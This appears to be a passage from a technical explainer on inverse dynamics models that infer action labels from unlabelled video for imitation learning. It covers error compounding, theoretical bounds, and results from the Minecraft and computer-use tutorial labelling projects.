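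Morin and colleagues used the same reasoning to improve LAPO, a method based on latent actions. A latent action is a code for the change between two frames, learned without action labels. LAPO learns these codes from unlabelled video, trains a policy to predict them, and only then uses the few labelled steps to translate the policy's codes into real actions. Their version, LAPO+, uses the labelled steps to translate the codes that the inverse model finds between two frames, labels all the video with the results, and trains the policy last. The scarce labels are therefore used for recognising actions instead of choosing them. LAPO+ consistently beat LAPO on Procgen, and with few labels both were often far better than ordinary labelling or behaviour cloning. With many labels, both tended to do worse than those two methods, so the codes may lose some information that plentiful labels would have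 supplied.

### When the future has to be predicted

A labeller works from the frame that really came next, but an agent that uses an IDM to choose its actions has to predict one. Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, worked out when this is worth doing. They measure the benefit of knowing a future state $s_{t+k}$, $k$ steps ahead, by how much it reduces the squared error of the best possible prediction of the action:

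$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{s_{t+k} \mid s_t}\big(\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+k}]\big)\Big] \ge 0$$

The inner expectation is the best guess at the action for one particular future, and $\Delta$ is how much that guess varies between futures. Suppose drivers who approach a post steer left (−1) or right (+1) equally often. Without knowing the future, the best guess under squared error is 0, which would hit the post, and its error is 1. Knowing the car's next position makes the guess exact and reduces the error to 0, so $\Delta = 1$. On a straight road where everyone steers straight ahead, knowing the future doesn't improve the guess, so $\Delta = 0$.

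Labelling real footage gets this benefit for free. For an agent, a wrong prediction can lead the IDM to a wrong action. In the simplest form of the condition that Schäfer and colleagues derive for large samples, the trade pays when

$$b_{\text{IDM}}^2 - b_{\text{BC}}^2 \le \Delta$$

where each $b^2$ is the squared bias, or systematic part of the error, of the IDM working from predicted states and of behaviour cloning. In its ICML 2026 version, *When Does Predictive Inverse Dynamics Outperform Behavior Cloning?* adds that prediction also introduces variance, so the benefit has to cover both. Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models* acknowledges that if predictions become too unreliable, the method does worse than behaviour cloning.

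However, squared error can make a sensible prediction look bad. If the model predicts a pass on the left and the recorded driver went right, the agent avoids the post, but the error is 4, four times the error for driving into it.

The researchers compared the two methods on four 2D navigation tasks in which an agent has to visit goals in order, with up to 50 human demonstrations of each task. To match the IDM-based method, behaviour cloning needed three times as many demonstrations on average, and up to five times as many. These ratios are rough because the experiment used only eight dataset sizes. The human player's actions varied most around the goals, where $\Delta$ was large and the action the IDM predicted changed with the future state it was given. Elsewhere, the IDM predicted much the same action whatever the future state, as a cloned policy would.

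A follow-up experiment fits the variance explanation less well. Schäfer and colleagues replaced the human player with a planner that always takes the same action in the same state, which leaves no variation for the future to explain and makes $\Delta$ zero. On the largest task, the IDM-based method then needed a fifth as many demonstrations as before to reach the 90% threshold, while behaviour cloning got worse. They attribute the improvement to more accurate state predictions, and suspect that behaviour cloning generalised badly from the planner's narrow routes. Simplicity may also have contributed, since the expert in Morin's mazes was just as predictable and the IDM still needed fewer labels.

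The 3D test was a 36-second tour with 11 milestones in the video game Bleeding Edge, which ran on a remote server with delays and visual glitches. With 15 demonstrations, Microsoft reports success rates of 85% for the IDM-based agent and about 60% for behaviour cloning, which needed over 66% more demonstrations to match it. The state predictor was almost trivial. It picked one demonstration and returned what had come next at the same point in that run, so the predictions needn't be sophisticated, at least for a fixed route. On a longer task used to tune both methods, behaviour cloning scored 88% and the IDM-based agent 86%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

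Developers can also prepare an IDM for bad predictions. *ForceWAM* (2026), a system for robot tasks that involve contact, trains its IDM on recorded futures and randomly distorts or omits some of them, so that the IDM depends less on an exact forecast. It also trains the IDM on "play" data, in which the robot moves about without completing the task. A policy trained on these recordings would learn to do the same, but they are valid examples for an IDM because each pairs a real change with a sequence of actions that produced it.

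## How do labelling errors spread into a policy trained on them?

Suppose a Minecraft player is crossing a narrow bridge over lava and taps the left key to stay in the middle. An IDM misses the tap and labels the step "forward". The player still stays on the bridge in the recording, but a policy cloned from many recordings mislabelled this way learns to walk straight where the players corrected their course. When it crosses a bridge, it drifts to the edge, where none of the players stood, so it has no examples of how to get back.

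Morin and colleagues proved a bound on a cloned policy's error in terms of its labeller's error, averaged over the states the expert visited. The expert never visited the edge of the bridge, so the bound does not cover the fall.

### Errors along a sequence of labels

Baker and colleagues' Minecraft labeller got 90.6% of keypresses right. If its errors were independent, the chance that 20 labels in a row (one second of play) were all correct would be

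$$0.906^{20} \approx 0.14$$

Labelling errors cluster in time, because they depend on what is on the screen and neighbouring frames look alike. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a labeller is 99.5% accurate in open play, which fills 80% of the video in long stretches, and 55% accurate in menus, which fill the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90.6%. About 72% of 20-step sequences are free of errors, and practically all of those are in open play. A policy trained on these labels might learn to walk well but never learn to craft a tool, because crafting is done in menus.

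Behaviour cloning treats each step as a separate example, so it can learn from correct labels even when the labels around them are wrong. The next frame comes from the recording, so an IDM's mistake at one step doesn't change it. Errors accumulate when a system adds the labels together, for instance when a robot replays a series of inferred displacements without checking its position.

How fast labelling errors accumulate depends on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose each inferred displacement has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 2$ mm. The variances add, so after $n$ steps the position is typically off by $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. A constant bias of $b = 0.5$ mm in each displacement puts the position off by $bn$. The two errors are equal when $n = (\sigma/b)^2 = 16$.

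| Steps | Drift from random error (mm) | Drift from bias (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 100 | 20 | 50 |

This bias would barely change the usual measures of accuracy. The root-mean-square error of a single label is 2 mm without it and 2.06 mm with it. The bias is much easier to detect by averaging the signed errors, because over 64 steps with ground-truth labels, the random part of the average shrinks to about 0.25 mm, half the bias.

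### What the policy learns from wrong labels

Training can remove random errors for the same reason. Suppose there are $K$ possible actions, and the labeller is wrong with probability $\eta$, choosing each wrong action equally often. In a situation where the expert always takes action $a^*$, the labels $\tilde a$ follow

$$P(\tilde a = a^*) = 1 - \eta, \qquad P(\tilde a = a) = \frac{\eta}{K-1} \ \text{ for every other } a$$

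The correct action remains the most frequent label as long as $\eta < 1 - 1/K$. With five actions and 40% of labels wrong, the correct action gets 60% of the labels and each of the others gets 10%.

The policy needs enough examples for the correct labels to outnumber the wrong ones. With two actions and 30% of labels wrong, the majority of 11 labels is wrong about 8% of the time. With 101 labels, the chance is below 1 in 10,000. The policy also has to choose the most probable action, because if it draws actions at random from the probabilities it has learned, it reproduces the labelling errors. However, always choosing the most probable action also removes any real variation in the expert's behaviour.

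If the IDM labels 70% of the left taps on bridges as "forward", then "forward" is the most frequent label for those steps, and more video only makes the policy more confident in it. The policy learns the error just as it would learn a skill, because nothing in the training data distinguishes the two. The same happens with mouse movements and other numerical actions, where a policy trained on squared error learns the average label, in which random errors cancel but a bias remains.

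Testing the policy on held-out video labelled by the same IDM can give a higher score to a policy that copies the IDM's errors. On the steps where the players tapped left, a policy that always walks forward agrees with 70% of the labels, while one that taps left agrees with only 30%. Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, decline to judge policies by accuracy because a policy can match a poor labeller's output 100% of the time and still perform badly.

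When frames are ambiguous, as in the wall example, IDMs tend to mislabel rare actions as common ones, so their errors are seldom symmetric. Torabi and colleagues' algorithm strengthens this tendency by keeping only the most likely action for each step.

### When the policy acts on its own

In ordinary supervised learning, a wrong prediction has no effect on the next input. In imitation it does, because the policy's action determines what it observes next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of the expert's states in which the policy chooses a different action from the expert, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the total cost $J$ satisfies

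$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

A worst case shows where the square comes from. Suppose a policy has an error rate of 0.1% on a 100-step task, and all of its errors fall on the first step. It then fails that step 10% of the time. If it can never recover, each failure loses all 100 steps, so the expected number of lost steps is 10, or $100^2 \times 0.001$. If each mistake lost only one step, the expected number would be 0.1. Random labelling errors are unlikely to concentrate on one step, but an IDM that misses the same action at the same point in every recording produces this pattern.

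The loss is much lower when mistakes are easy to correct. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound of $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. A player who steps off a path in a meadow can step back on, so $u$ is small, but on the bridge $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left.

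This bound has a stricter condition, which is that $\epsilon$ must be small in the states that the policy itself reaches. To meet it, the paper's algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the policy act, asks the expert what it would have done in each state, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. Nobody can ask the people in an old video what they would have done, and an IDM can't supply these answers because it only infers the action that was taken. Given a recording of the policy walking off the bridge, it infers that the policy walked forward, but the policy needs to learn the action that would have kept it on the bridge.

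Inferred labels also weaken the original bound. Training measures how often the policy disagrees with its labels, but $\epsilon$ concerns the expert's real actions. The true error can be as large as the two error rates combined:

$$\epsilon \le \epsilon_{\text{fit}} + \epsilon_{\text{label}}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is the policy's rate of disagreement with the labels and $\epsilon_{\text{label}}$ is the labeller's error rate. Even if the policy fits its labels perfectly, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100 in a 100-step task when the labeller is wrong 1% of the time. That is the highest possible cost, so the bound guarantees nothing. The policy may still do well, especially if the errors are random or easy to recover from.

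### When long tasks are no harder

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that behaviour cloning is inherently bad at long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the problem comes from the way earlier work measured and minimised the error. They analysed cloning with the log loss, which is the loss given earlier for behaviour cloning and the usual choice in practice. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the policy's shortfall in total reward is at most

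$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model could represent. The length of the task does not appear. If only the final outcome earns a reward, $R$ is constant and a longer task needs no more recordings. If every step earns a reward, $R$ grows with $T$, so the shortfall is linear in $T$ instead of quadratic. This assumes that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as neural network policies normally do. With separate parameters for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic cost returns.

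The proof uses the probability that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a whole run, rather than at a single step. Until the first departure, the two have taken the same actions and reached the same states, so the calculation can use either one's states. The shift from the expert's states to the policy's, which causes the problem in the older analysis, therefore adds no extra error. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task, as the theory predicts.

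The guarantee depends on the policy becoming more like the expert as the number of recordings grows. With inferred labels, the policy may instead learn to reproduce the labeller's errors. The states in the data come from real players, but the labels show fewer left taps than those players made to stay on the bridge. Training on more video brings the policy closer to the labelled behaviour, but doesn't reduce the difference between that behaviour and what the players did. If a policy repeated a labeller's 9.4% error rate independently at each step, it would depart from the expert within 20 steps 86% of the time, however much video it had trained on.

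Inferred labels can also break the assumption that the expert is predictable. If the IDM draws labels from its probabilities, an expert who always takes the same action in a given situation appears to act partly at random. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert acts randomly and every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

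A further assumption is that the model can represent the expert's policy. It can't if, for example, the expert relies on memory and the model receives only the current frame. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the difference between two policies by the squared Hellinger distance between the runs they produce, which is 0 when the runs have identical distributions. Even if the best available policy is within $\varepsilon^2$ of the expert, log-loss cloning can select one whose distance is of the order of $\varepsilon^2 T$. Changing the loss can help, but they prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step will, in the worst case, multiply the best available policy's distance by a factor that grows in proportion to $T$.

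Their theorems concern limited models trained on correct actions. When a capable model is trained on wrong actions, the policy that best fits the data also differs from the expert, and in both cases more data doesn't remove the difference. The favourable results for long tasks may therefore not carry over to inferred labels.

### Actions that are numbers

For joint angles, steering and other continuous actions, the theory is less favourable even when every label is exact. The results above rely on the policy choosing exactly the same action as the expert most of the time. That is realistic for keypresses but practically never happens with real numbers, because a policy that should output 0.5 will output something like 0.5001. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a model can learn a simple function to within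 $1/n$ from $n$ exact examples and still match it exactly with probability zero. Rounding the actions into bins makes exact matches possible but introduces a rounding error, which can also compound.

They then prove that small errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially both when the controls are at zero and when the expert controls the system. For some such systems, the policy's error on the expert's states can be as small as $\epsilon_n$, while its error when it acts for $T$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^T\epsilon_n$, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 131.

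The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations are too sparse to tell apart. Each has an expert whose corrections stabilise it but would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any learner that tries to imitate the expert therefore risks destabilising one of the systems. The result covers every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations, provided the policy it produces is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has either no randomness or the same amount in every state.

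In a simulation of one of these systems, random actions and no action both led to larger errors at first than the learned policies did, but those errors did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy. Ordinary cloning with squared error accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise and so can represent complicated distributions, did better. Executing its actions in blocks of four or eight, without new observations in between, improved it further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states.

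These are worst cases, and a walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments showed no such growth, though its actions were also continuous. However, the proofs use exact labels, so $\epsilon_n$ shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, while an IDM's bias would not shrink.

The controller that carries out the policy's actions matters too. Many robot policies output a target position, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller pulls the joint towards it while damping the movement. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, shows that independent errors with a mean of zero then remain bounded. In the simplest case, the variance of the position error settles at

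$$\frac{\sigma^2\alpha}{2\beta}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the intensity of the action errors, $\alpha$ is the stiffness of the controller and $\beta$ is its damping. Random error therefore levels off instead of growing as $\sqrt{n}$. A stiff controller with little damping amplifies errors most, so a policy with a lower validation loss can fail more often than one with a higher loss and a gentler controller.

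Seo says persistent bias fits these assumptions poorly, but the same equation of motion still shows that a constant bias in the target would make the joint settle at a constant offset equal to the bias. A labeller that is always 0.5 mm off would then put the robot 0.5 mm off at step 100. If the labels are displacements and each one starts from where the last one ended, the error would instead add up to 50 mm by that step. Neither calculation includes new errors that the policy makes because it is in an unfamiliar position.

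### Retraining the labeller on the policy's own runs

An agent that can act in the environment can easily collect ground-truth labels by logging its own actions. Torabi and colleagues used this to improve the IDM in Behavioral Cloning from Observation (BCO). The basic version trains the IDM only once, on the agent's random actions. The extended version then repeats a loop in which the agent runs its new policy, retrains the IDM on the resulting data, relabels the same demonstrations and trains the policy on the new labels.

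The loop is meant to give the IDM training data from situations like those in the demonstrations, which random actions may seldom reach. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. The basic version did worse there than methods that had access to the expert's actions, perhaps because 2,000 random steps rarely include a successful climb. In the extended version, performance improved as the agent gathered more experience per round. On the hardest task, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the loop with five demonstrations used between about 600,000 and 3.4 million steps on top of the 500,000 random ones.

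Monteiro and colleagues traced how the loop can also go wrong. They used mazes with the start at the top left and the exit at the bottom right, so the expert rarely needed to go north or west. The early policies were poor, and their runs contained few useful examples of these moves. Although each logged action was correct, after two rounds the retrained IDM had stopped predicting "north" and "west", two of the four possible actions. The policy then learned from labels that never included those actions, got stuck repeating the same few moves, and produced more runs without north or west moves.

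On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert, BCO scored 0.883 in mazes of 3 by 3 squares, −0.112 at 5 by 5 and −0.416 at 10 by 10. The proposed remedy keeps random data in the IDM's training set. If the policy succeeds in 30% of its runs, about 30% of the next training set comes from those successful runs and the rest from the original random exploration. In the 5 by 5 mazes, this change alone raised the score to 0.717. Adding self-attention, a network component that helps the model relate distant parts of an image, raised it to 0.960, although self-attention without the new sampling scored −0.415. The method requires knowing which runs reached the goal, which observation alone may not reveal.

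Vanishing actions are probably only part of the reason for the low scores. Behaviour cloning with the expert's true actions scored −0.921 in the same 5 by 5 mazes, so a policy could fail there even with perfect labels.

*Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation* works out when the loop should converge. Its version, BCO*, replaces the random exploration with a small set of labelled demonstrations, which produce a first policy with error rate $\epsilon_0$. That policy has to be good enough to spend some of its time in states like those the expert visits. The paper shows that about $1 - u\epsilon_0$ of its experience is useful, where $u$ is twice the cost of the worst single mistake. If such a mistake costs five steps, $u$ is 10 and the error rate has to be below 10%. Half of the experience is useful at an error rate of 5%, but only a tenth is at 9%,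 so the agent then needs ten times as many steps as it would if all of it were useful. Retraining continually, instead of once, makes this factor logarithmic. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of a run, $u$ grows with the length of the task and the permitted error rate shrinks towards zero.

The analysis also assumes that the IDM can learn to label correctly given enough data, so it does not cover ambiguities that more data cannot remove. In practice, the researchers found that the IDM could not always reach perfect accuracy. Even so, with only 25 runs collected per round, BCO* came close to expert performance on MountainCar and Ant and performed comparably to its expert on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. An earlier group had tried a similar loop with poor results, which the paper attributes to starting from a random policy.

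Even if the loop converges, the policy can at best match behaviour cloning with the true actions. The loop improves the labels on the expert's states but adds no demonstrations of what to do elsewhere, so a policy that drifts to the edge of the bridge still has nothing to imitate. Imperfect demonstrators can help because their recordings also show how to recover from mistakes. In the BCO* experiments, the researchers added small random errors to the experts' actions, and the policies improved less when those errors were removed.

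## How well has labelling worked on game and computer-use video?

People in online videos also make and correct mistakes, such as falling off a ledge in Minecraft or opening the wrong menu in a software tutorial. Four projects have labelled such video on a large scale. Baker and colleagues labelled Minecraft video, and Standard Intelligence labelled screen recordings of tasks ranging from film editing to coding. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) labelled software tutorials from YouTube. All four trained better agents with the labels, but their labellers were much more reliable for some actions than for others.

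| Project | Ground-truth labels used to train the IDM | Video labelled | What one label describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | 1,962 hours of contractors' play | About 70,000 hours | Keys and mouse movement in one frame |
| Standard Intelligence | 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings | 11 million hours | One key press, key release, scroll or mouse movement |
| Lu and colleagues | 154 hours of logged computer use, for the part that finds actions | 39,000 tutorials | One click, drag, scroll, keypress or stretch of typing |
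| Song and colleagues | Over 600,000 automated actions on web pages | 53,125 tutorials | One of six basic actions between two frames |

### Seventy thousand hours of Minecraft

Baker and colleagues paid contractors $20 an hour for the logged play that trained their IDM. They found about 270,000 hours of video by searching the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". Much of it was unsuitable because it showed other game modes, or had logos, subscribe buttons or the player's face over the picture. The researchers paid workers to sort 8,800 frames, trained a classifier on the results to recognise clean frames, and discarded any video in which fewer than 80% of the frames were clean. They kept clean stretches of at least five seconds from the rest, which left about 70,000 hours.

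The IDM processes 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play. Its first layer combines each frame with the two before and the two after, and later layers compare all 128. The last frame in a clip has no later frames after it, so the IDM can only predict its action without seeing what follows, as a policy would. To avoid this, Baker and colleagues moved the clip forward by 64 frames at a time and kept only the labels for the middle 64. Except at the start and end of a video, every label they kept had at least about 1.6 seconds of play on either side.

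The IDM's 90.6% accuracy on keypresses comes from held-out contractor play. On the same recordings, its mouse movements had an $R^2$ of 0.97, which means that they accounted for 97% of the variance in the real ones. $R^2$ uses squared errors, so large movements dominate it. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a player turns the camera 100 times, with 98 turns of 1 degree and 2 of 50 degrees, half of each kind to the left and half to the right. A labeller that gets both large turns right and misses all the small ones scores

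$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{98 \times 1^2}{98 \times 1^2 + 2 \times 50^2} \approx 0.98$$

The real IDM is unlikely to be that bad, because it sorts mouse movements into bins that are narrowest for small movements. But errors in small movements would barely lower $R^2$, and these movements matter in Minecraft, where players craft tools by dragging items between slots in a menu. Similarly, the keypress figure covers all the keys together, so it could hide poor results on rare ones. Both figures also come from contractors' recordings, because online videos have no logs to check the labels against.

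A policy cloned from the labelled video learned to chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 970 consecutive actions. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with the contractors' 5.44. Smaller policies cloned from up to 1,000 hours of the contractors' play, with ground-truth labels, made none. Only policies trained on more than 5,000 hours of video made any.

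After fine-tuning on contractors' recordings of house-building, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables and began to make stone tools. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on videos of the early game, then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. The resulting agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, while human players with the same goal made one in 12%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning from scratch earned almost no reward. The successful agent never trained directly on contractors' keypresses, so it had learned enough from inferred labels for trial and error to work.

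Players gave no input in 35% of time steps, but early policies often took this null action in more than 95%, so Baker and colleagues deleted null steps from the training data. Deleting them probably also made some labelling errors harmless. If the IDM missed the only key a player was pressing, it labelled the step as null, and the filter removed it, so no policy learned to do nothing there.

### How accurate did the labeller need to be?

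To test how much IDM quality mattered, Baker and colleagues trained IDMs on increasing amounts of contractor play. Each IDM labelled the same 3,000 or so hours of early-game video, and the researchers used behavioural cloning to train a new policy on each set of labels. Policies crafted nothing unless their IDM had at least 10 hours of training data, and they made crafting tables only when it had at least 50. Crafting rates rose quickly up to 100 hours and then levelled off, so most of the 1,962 hours of contractor play may have been unnecessary. A hundred hours cost about $2,000.

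The IDM's accuracy kept improving with more data, but this no longer affected crafting. The remaining errors may have been random enough for 3,000 hours of video to average them out. Or the better IDMs may all have made the same systematic errors, which held back every policy equally. A policy trained on the same videos with their true actions would settle the question, but nobody recorded those actions. The researchers also trained only one policy for each amount of data, so small differences could be due to chance.

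Baker and colleagues tracked the policy's loss on two kinds of recording during the main training run, which made 30 passes, or epochs, through the data. The loss on held-out web video, which measures how far the policy's predictions differ from the IDM's labels, kept falling. The loss on contractors' play, which measures how far they differ from logged keypresses, began to rise after epoch 7, but the amount the policy collected and crafted did not fall.

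In the paper's Appendix H, Baker and colleagues compare models with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million parameters. The largest had the lowest loss on web video, but the smallest had the lowest loss on contractors' play and also played best, even making some wooden tools. The contractors' recordings came from the same game software as the tests, while web videos may look different. The researchers suggest that the larger models had adapted too closely to how web video looks. After all three were fine-tuned on recordings of contractors building houses, the order reversed and the largest played best. Its loss on other contractor recordings also dropped after only a few training steps. The researchers take this as support for their explanation but call the evidence inconclusive.

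The same pattern could appear if the models learned the IDM's systematic errors, which a larger model can copy more closely. Fine-tuning on the house-building recordings would correct either problem, because they had both the right visual appearance and the right labels. Whatever the cause, agreement with inferred labels did not reliably predict which model played best.

### Eleven million hours of screen recordings

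Standard Intelligence used about twenty times as much labelled data as Baker and colleagues. It converts contractors' logs into a sequence of tokens, one for each key press, key release and scroll. It splits each mouse movement into horizontal and vertical parts, measures them relative to the size of the screen, and puts each part in one of 49 bins. The bins are narrower for smaller movements, so a slight adjustment over a button gets a more precise label than a sweep across the screen. A separate model compresses the video so that nearly two hours fit into a million tokens, which lets the labeller use minutes of context instead of six seconds.

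The labeller is a masked diffusion model trained to predict hidden action tokens. It labels a new video in 16 steps, filling in its most confident labels first and using them to predict the rest.

For example, suppose someone types "weather" into a search box and a page of results appears. The letters are easy to label because they show up on screen, but the page could have loaded because the person pressed Enter or clicked the search button. If the model has already determined that the mouse was still and nowhere near the button, Enter becomes more likely. The same procedure can compound a mistake, because the model uses a confident but wrong early label as evidence for every later one. Standard Intelligence found that this model labelled better than the alternatives it tried, and that the non-causal approach overfitted much more slowly than causal models.

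The company then trained some policies on inferred labels and others on contractors' logs. It compared them at several points during training, with 5,000 attempts at each task each time. The policies trained on inferred labels did better at hitting targets with the mouse, remembering symbols, and operating menus and buttons. They improved more slowly on verbal tasks and typing, which the company attributes to labelling noise. It is considering mixing both kinds of data for larger models.

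Standard Intelligence describes the overall result as near parity with ground-truth labels, but the experiment compared two collections of video rather than two sets of labels for the same video. The web recordings were more plentiful and probably more varied, which could explain their advantage on mouse tasks even if their labels were worse. The contractor results also stop early because training had begun to repeat the same recordings. Typing could have improved faster on the contractors' recordings because contractors typed more, or typed more of the kind of text used in the tests. A cleaner experiment would set aside some contractor recordings, label them with the IDM, and train one policy on those labels and another on the real logs. Standard Intelligence reports neither this comparison nor accuracy figures for individual actions.

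### Learning from software tutorials

Lu and colleagues collected about 10,000 hours of tutorials and used a cursor detector to keep the 7,377 hours that showed someone using a computer. Their IDM works in two stages. A detector marks the type of each action and when it started and ended, such as a click between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. A recogniser then infers the details from that segment, such as where the click landed or what the person typed. The researchers built both by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL, a general 7-billion-parameter model for images and text, on logged computer use. The two stages produced 1.52 million labelled steps from 39,000 videos.

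A language model, GPT-5, then wrote a first-person reason for every step, using the inferred action, the screen before and after it, and the narration. If the inferred action is wrong, GPT-5 may write a convincing reason for a click that never happened.

Song and colleagues trained their IDM on web page actions performed by automated browsers rather than people. The browsers logged each action with a screenshot from before and after it, producing more than 600,000 exactly labelled examples in three and a half days. However, when the change between screenshots is ambiguous, the IDM falls back on patterns from the script that ran the browsers. The script clicked about 45% of the time and typed common English words from a list of about 5,000, unlike people who make spreadsheet tutorials.

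Both groups tested their agents on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of a benchmark with 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. An agent that Lu and colleagues trained only on human demonstrations completed 9.3% of the tasks. When they trained it on the labelled videos first, it completed 15.8% with up to 50 steps per task. The extra training was much longer than the training on demonstrations and included some separate data on locating buttons and other items, so the labelled actions may not account for the whole gain. Song and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 1.9% to 13.0%, and that of UI-TARS-1.5, a model of similar size already trained to use computers, from 27.3% to 31.1%.

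These scores are far below today's best. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026 and the best agent system at 90.2%. Tasks in a harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, although that run used modified tasks and grading. Both scores include partial credit, and Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed only 41.7% of the tasks. These results don't show whether inferred labels contributed to the leading models' abilities.

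Song and colleagues tested whether stronger models could benefit from labelled tutorials by adding three to their prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the three general models tested, went from 43.9% to 45.5%, a gain of about six tasks. Screenshots alone did not change its score. Adding the inferred actions raised it to 44.4%, and adding written reasoning from another model produced the rest of the gain. Today's models are far more capable than Claude 4 Sonnet, so this experiment is weak evidence of how much they would gain.

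### Which actions do labellers get right?

Lu and colleagues tested their detector on 23 hours of recordings with 20,282 logged actions. They counted a detection as correct if it had the right type and any overlap in time with the real action. They had no logs for the YouTube videos, so reviewers checked 500 inferred actions and accepted those that would plausibly have produced the change on screen. Song and colleagues used 100 examples of each action from their automated browsing.

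| Action | Actions found, Lu and colleagues | Plausible details on YouTube, Lu and colleagues | Correct on automated browsing, Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 76% | 71% | 95% |
| Scroll | 80% | 74% | 93% |
| Typing | 64% | 67% | 86% |
| Drag | 52% | 37% | Not tested as one action |
| Keypress outside typing | 8% | 36% | Not covered |
| Mouse movement | Not tested | Not tested | 89% |

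Both projects label clicks and scrolls most accurately. The cursor shows where a click probably landed, and scrolling moves everything on the page. Typing is harder because the labeller has to read small text and reproduce it exactly. One wrong letter can break a password or a line of code, while a click a few pixels off centre still hits its button. Drags are also difficult, because both the start and the end have to be right.

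The detector performs by far the worst on keypresses outside typing. In a test containing 842 of them, it reported 177, and only about 71 of those were correct. Lu and colleagues attribute this to subtle visual evidence. A shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main cause, because the training logs contained about 139,000 keypresses of this kind. The finished dataset still includes about 146,000 labels for such keypresses. If 36% of these labels are plausible, as in the YouTube check, about 93,000 are wrong.

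Song and colleagues left out keyboard shortcuts because automated browsing rarely produces them. When someone in a video presses Ctrl+Z, this IDM has to label the change as one of its six actions, so the label will be wrong. They argue that an agent can manage without shortcuts because most have a menu equivalent. That may be true, but a labeller has to identify what the person actually did.

Their higher percentages partly reflect an easier test. The researchers discarded any example, except waits, in which fewer than 50 pixels changed, which removed most actions that had no visible effect. The test also had only one action between each pair of screenshots. The researchers sampled the YouTube videos at one frame per second, so several actions could fall between frames, since a person can easily click, move the mouse and start typing within a second. They did not measure the IDM's accuracy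 on those videos.

The YouTube figures are therefore a better guide to video found online, and they are much lower. In a separate check of ten tutorials, Lu and colleagues' detector found about 70% of the actions. Reviewers accepted 66% of the recogniser's answers across all action types. Together, these rates suggest that roughly half of the actions in a tutorial get a plausible label. The share with a correct label is probably lower, because the reviewers could accept a click on a search button even if the person had pressed Enter.

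### Did more video make up for the errors?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the labels. Song and colleagues labelled the same tutorials with their IDM and with TongUI, an earlier method that uses UI-TARS-1.5 to identify the actions. On automated browsing, TongUI labelled 72.3% of actions correctly and the IDM 91.7%. The researchers then trained agents on each set of labels and tested them on OSWorld-Verified and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows.

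| Agent and benchmark | No video training | TongUI's labels | The IDM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL could barely use a computer and improved even with the worse labels. UI-TARS-1.5 was already fairly good, and the worse labels undid some of what it had learned, even with more than 53,000 videos. The error rate may not be the only reason, because TongUI's labels came from UI-TARS-1.5 itself, and training on them would have reinforced its own systematic errors.

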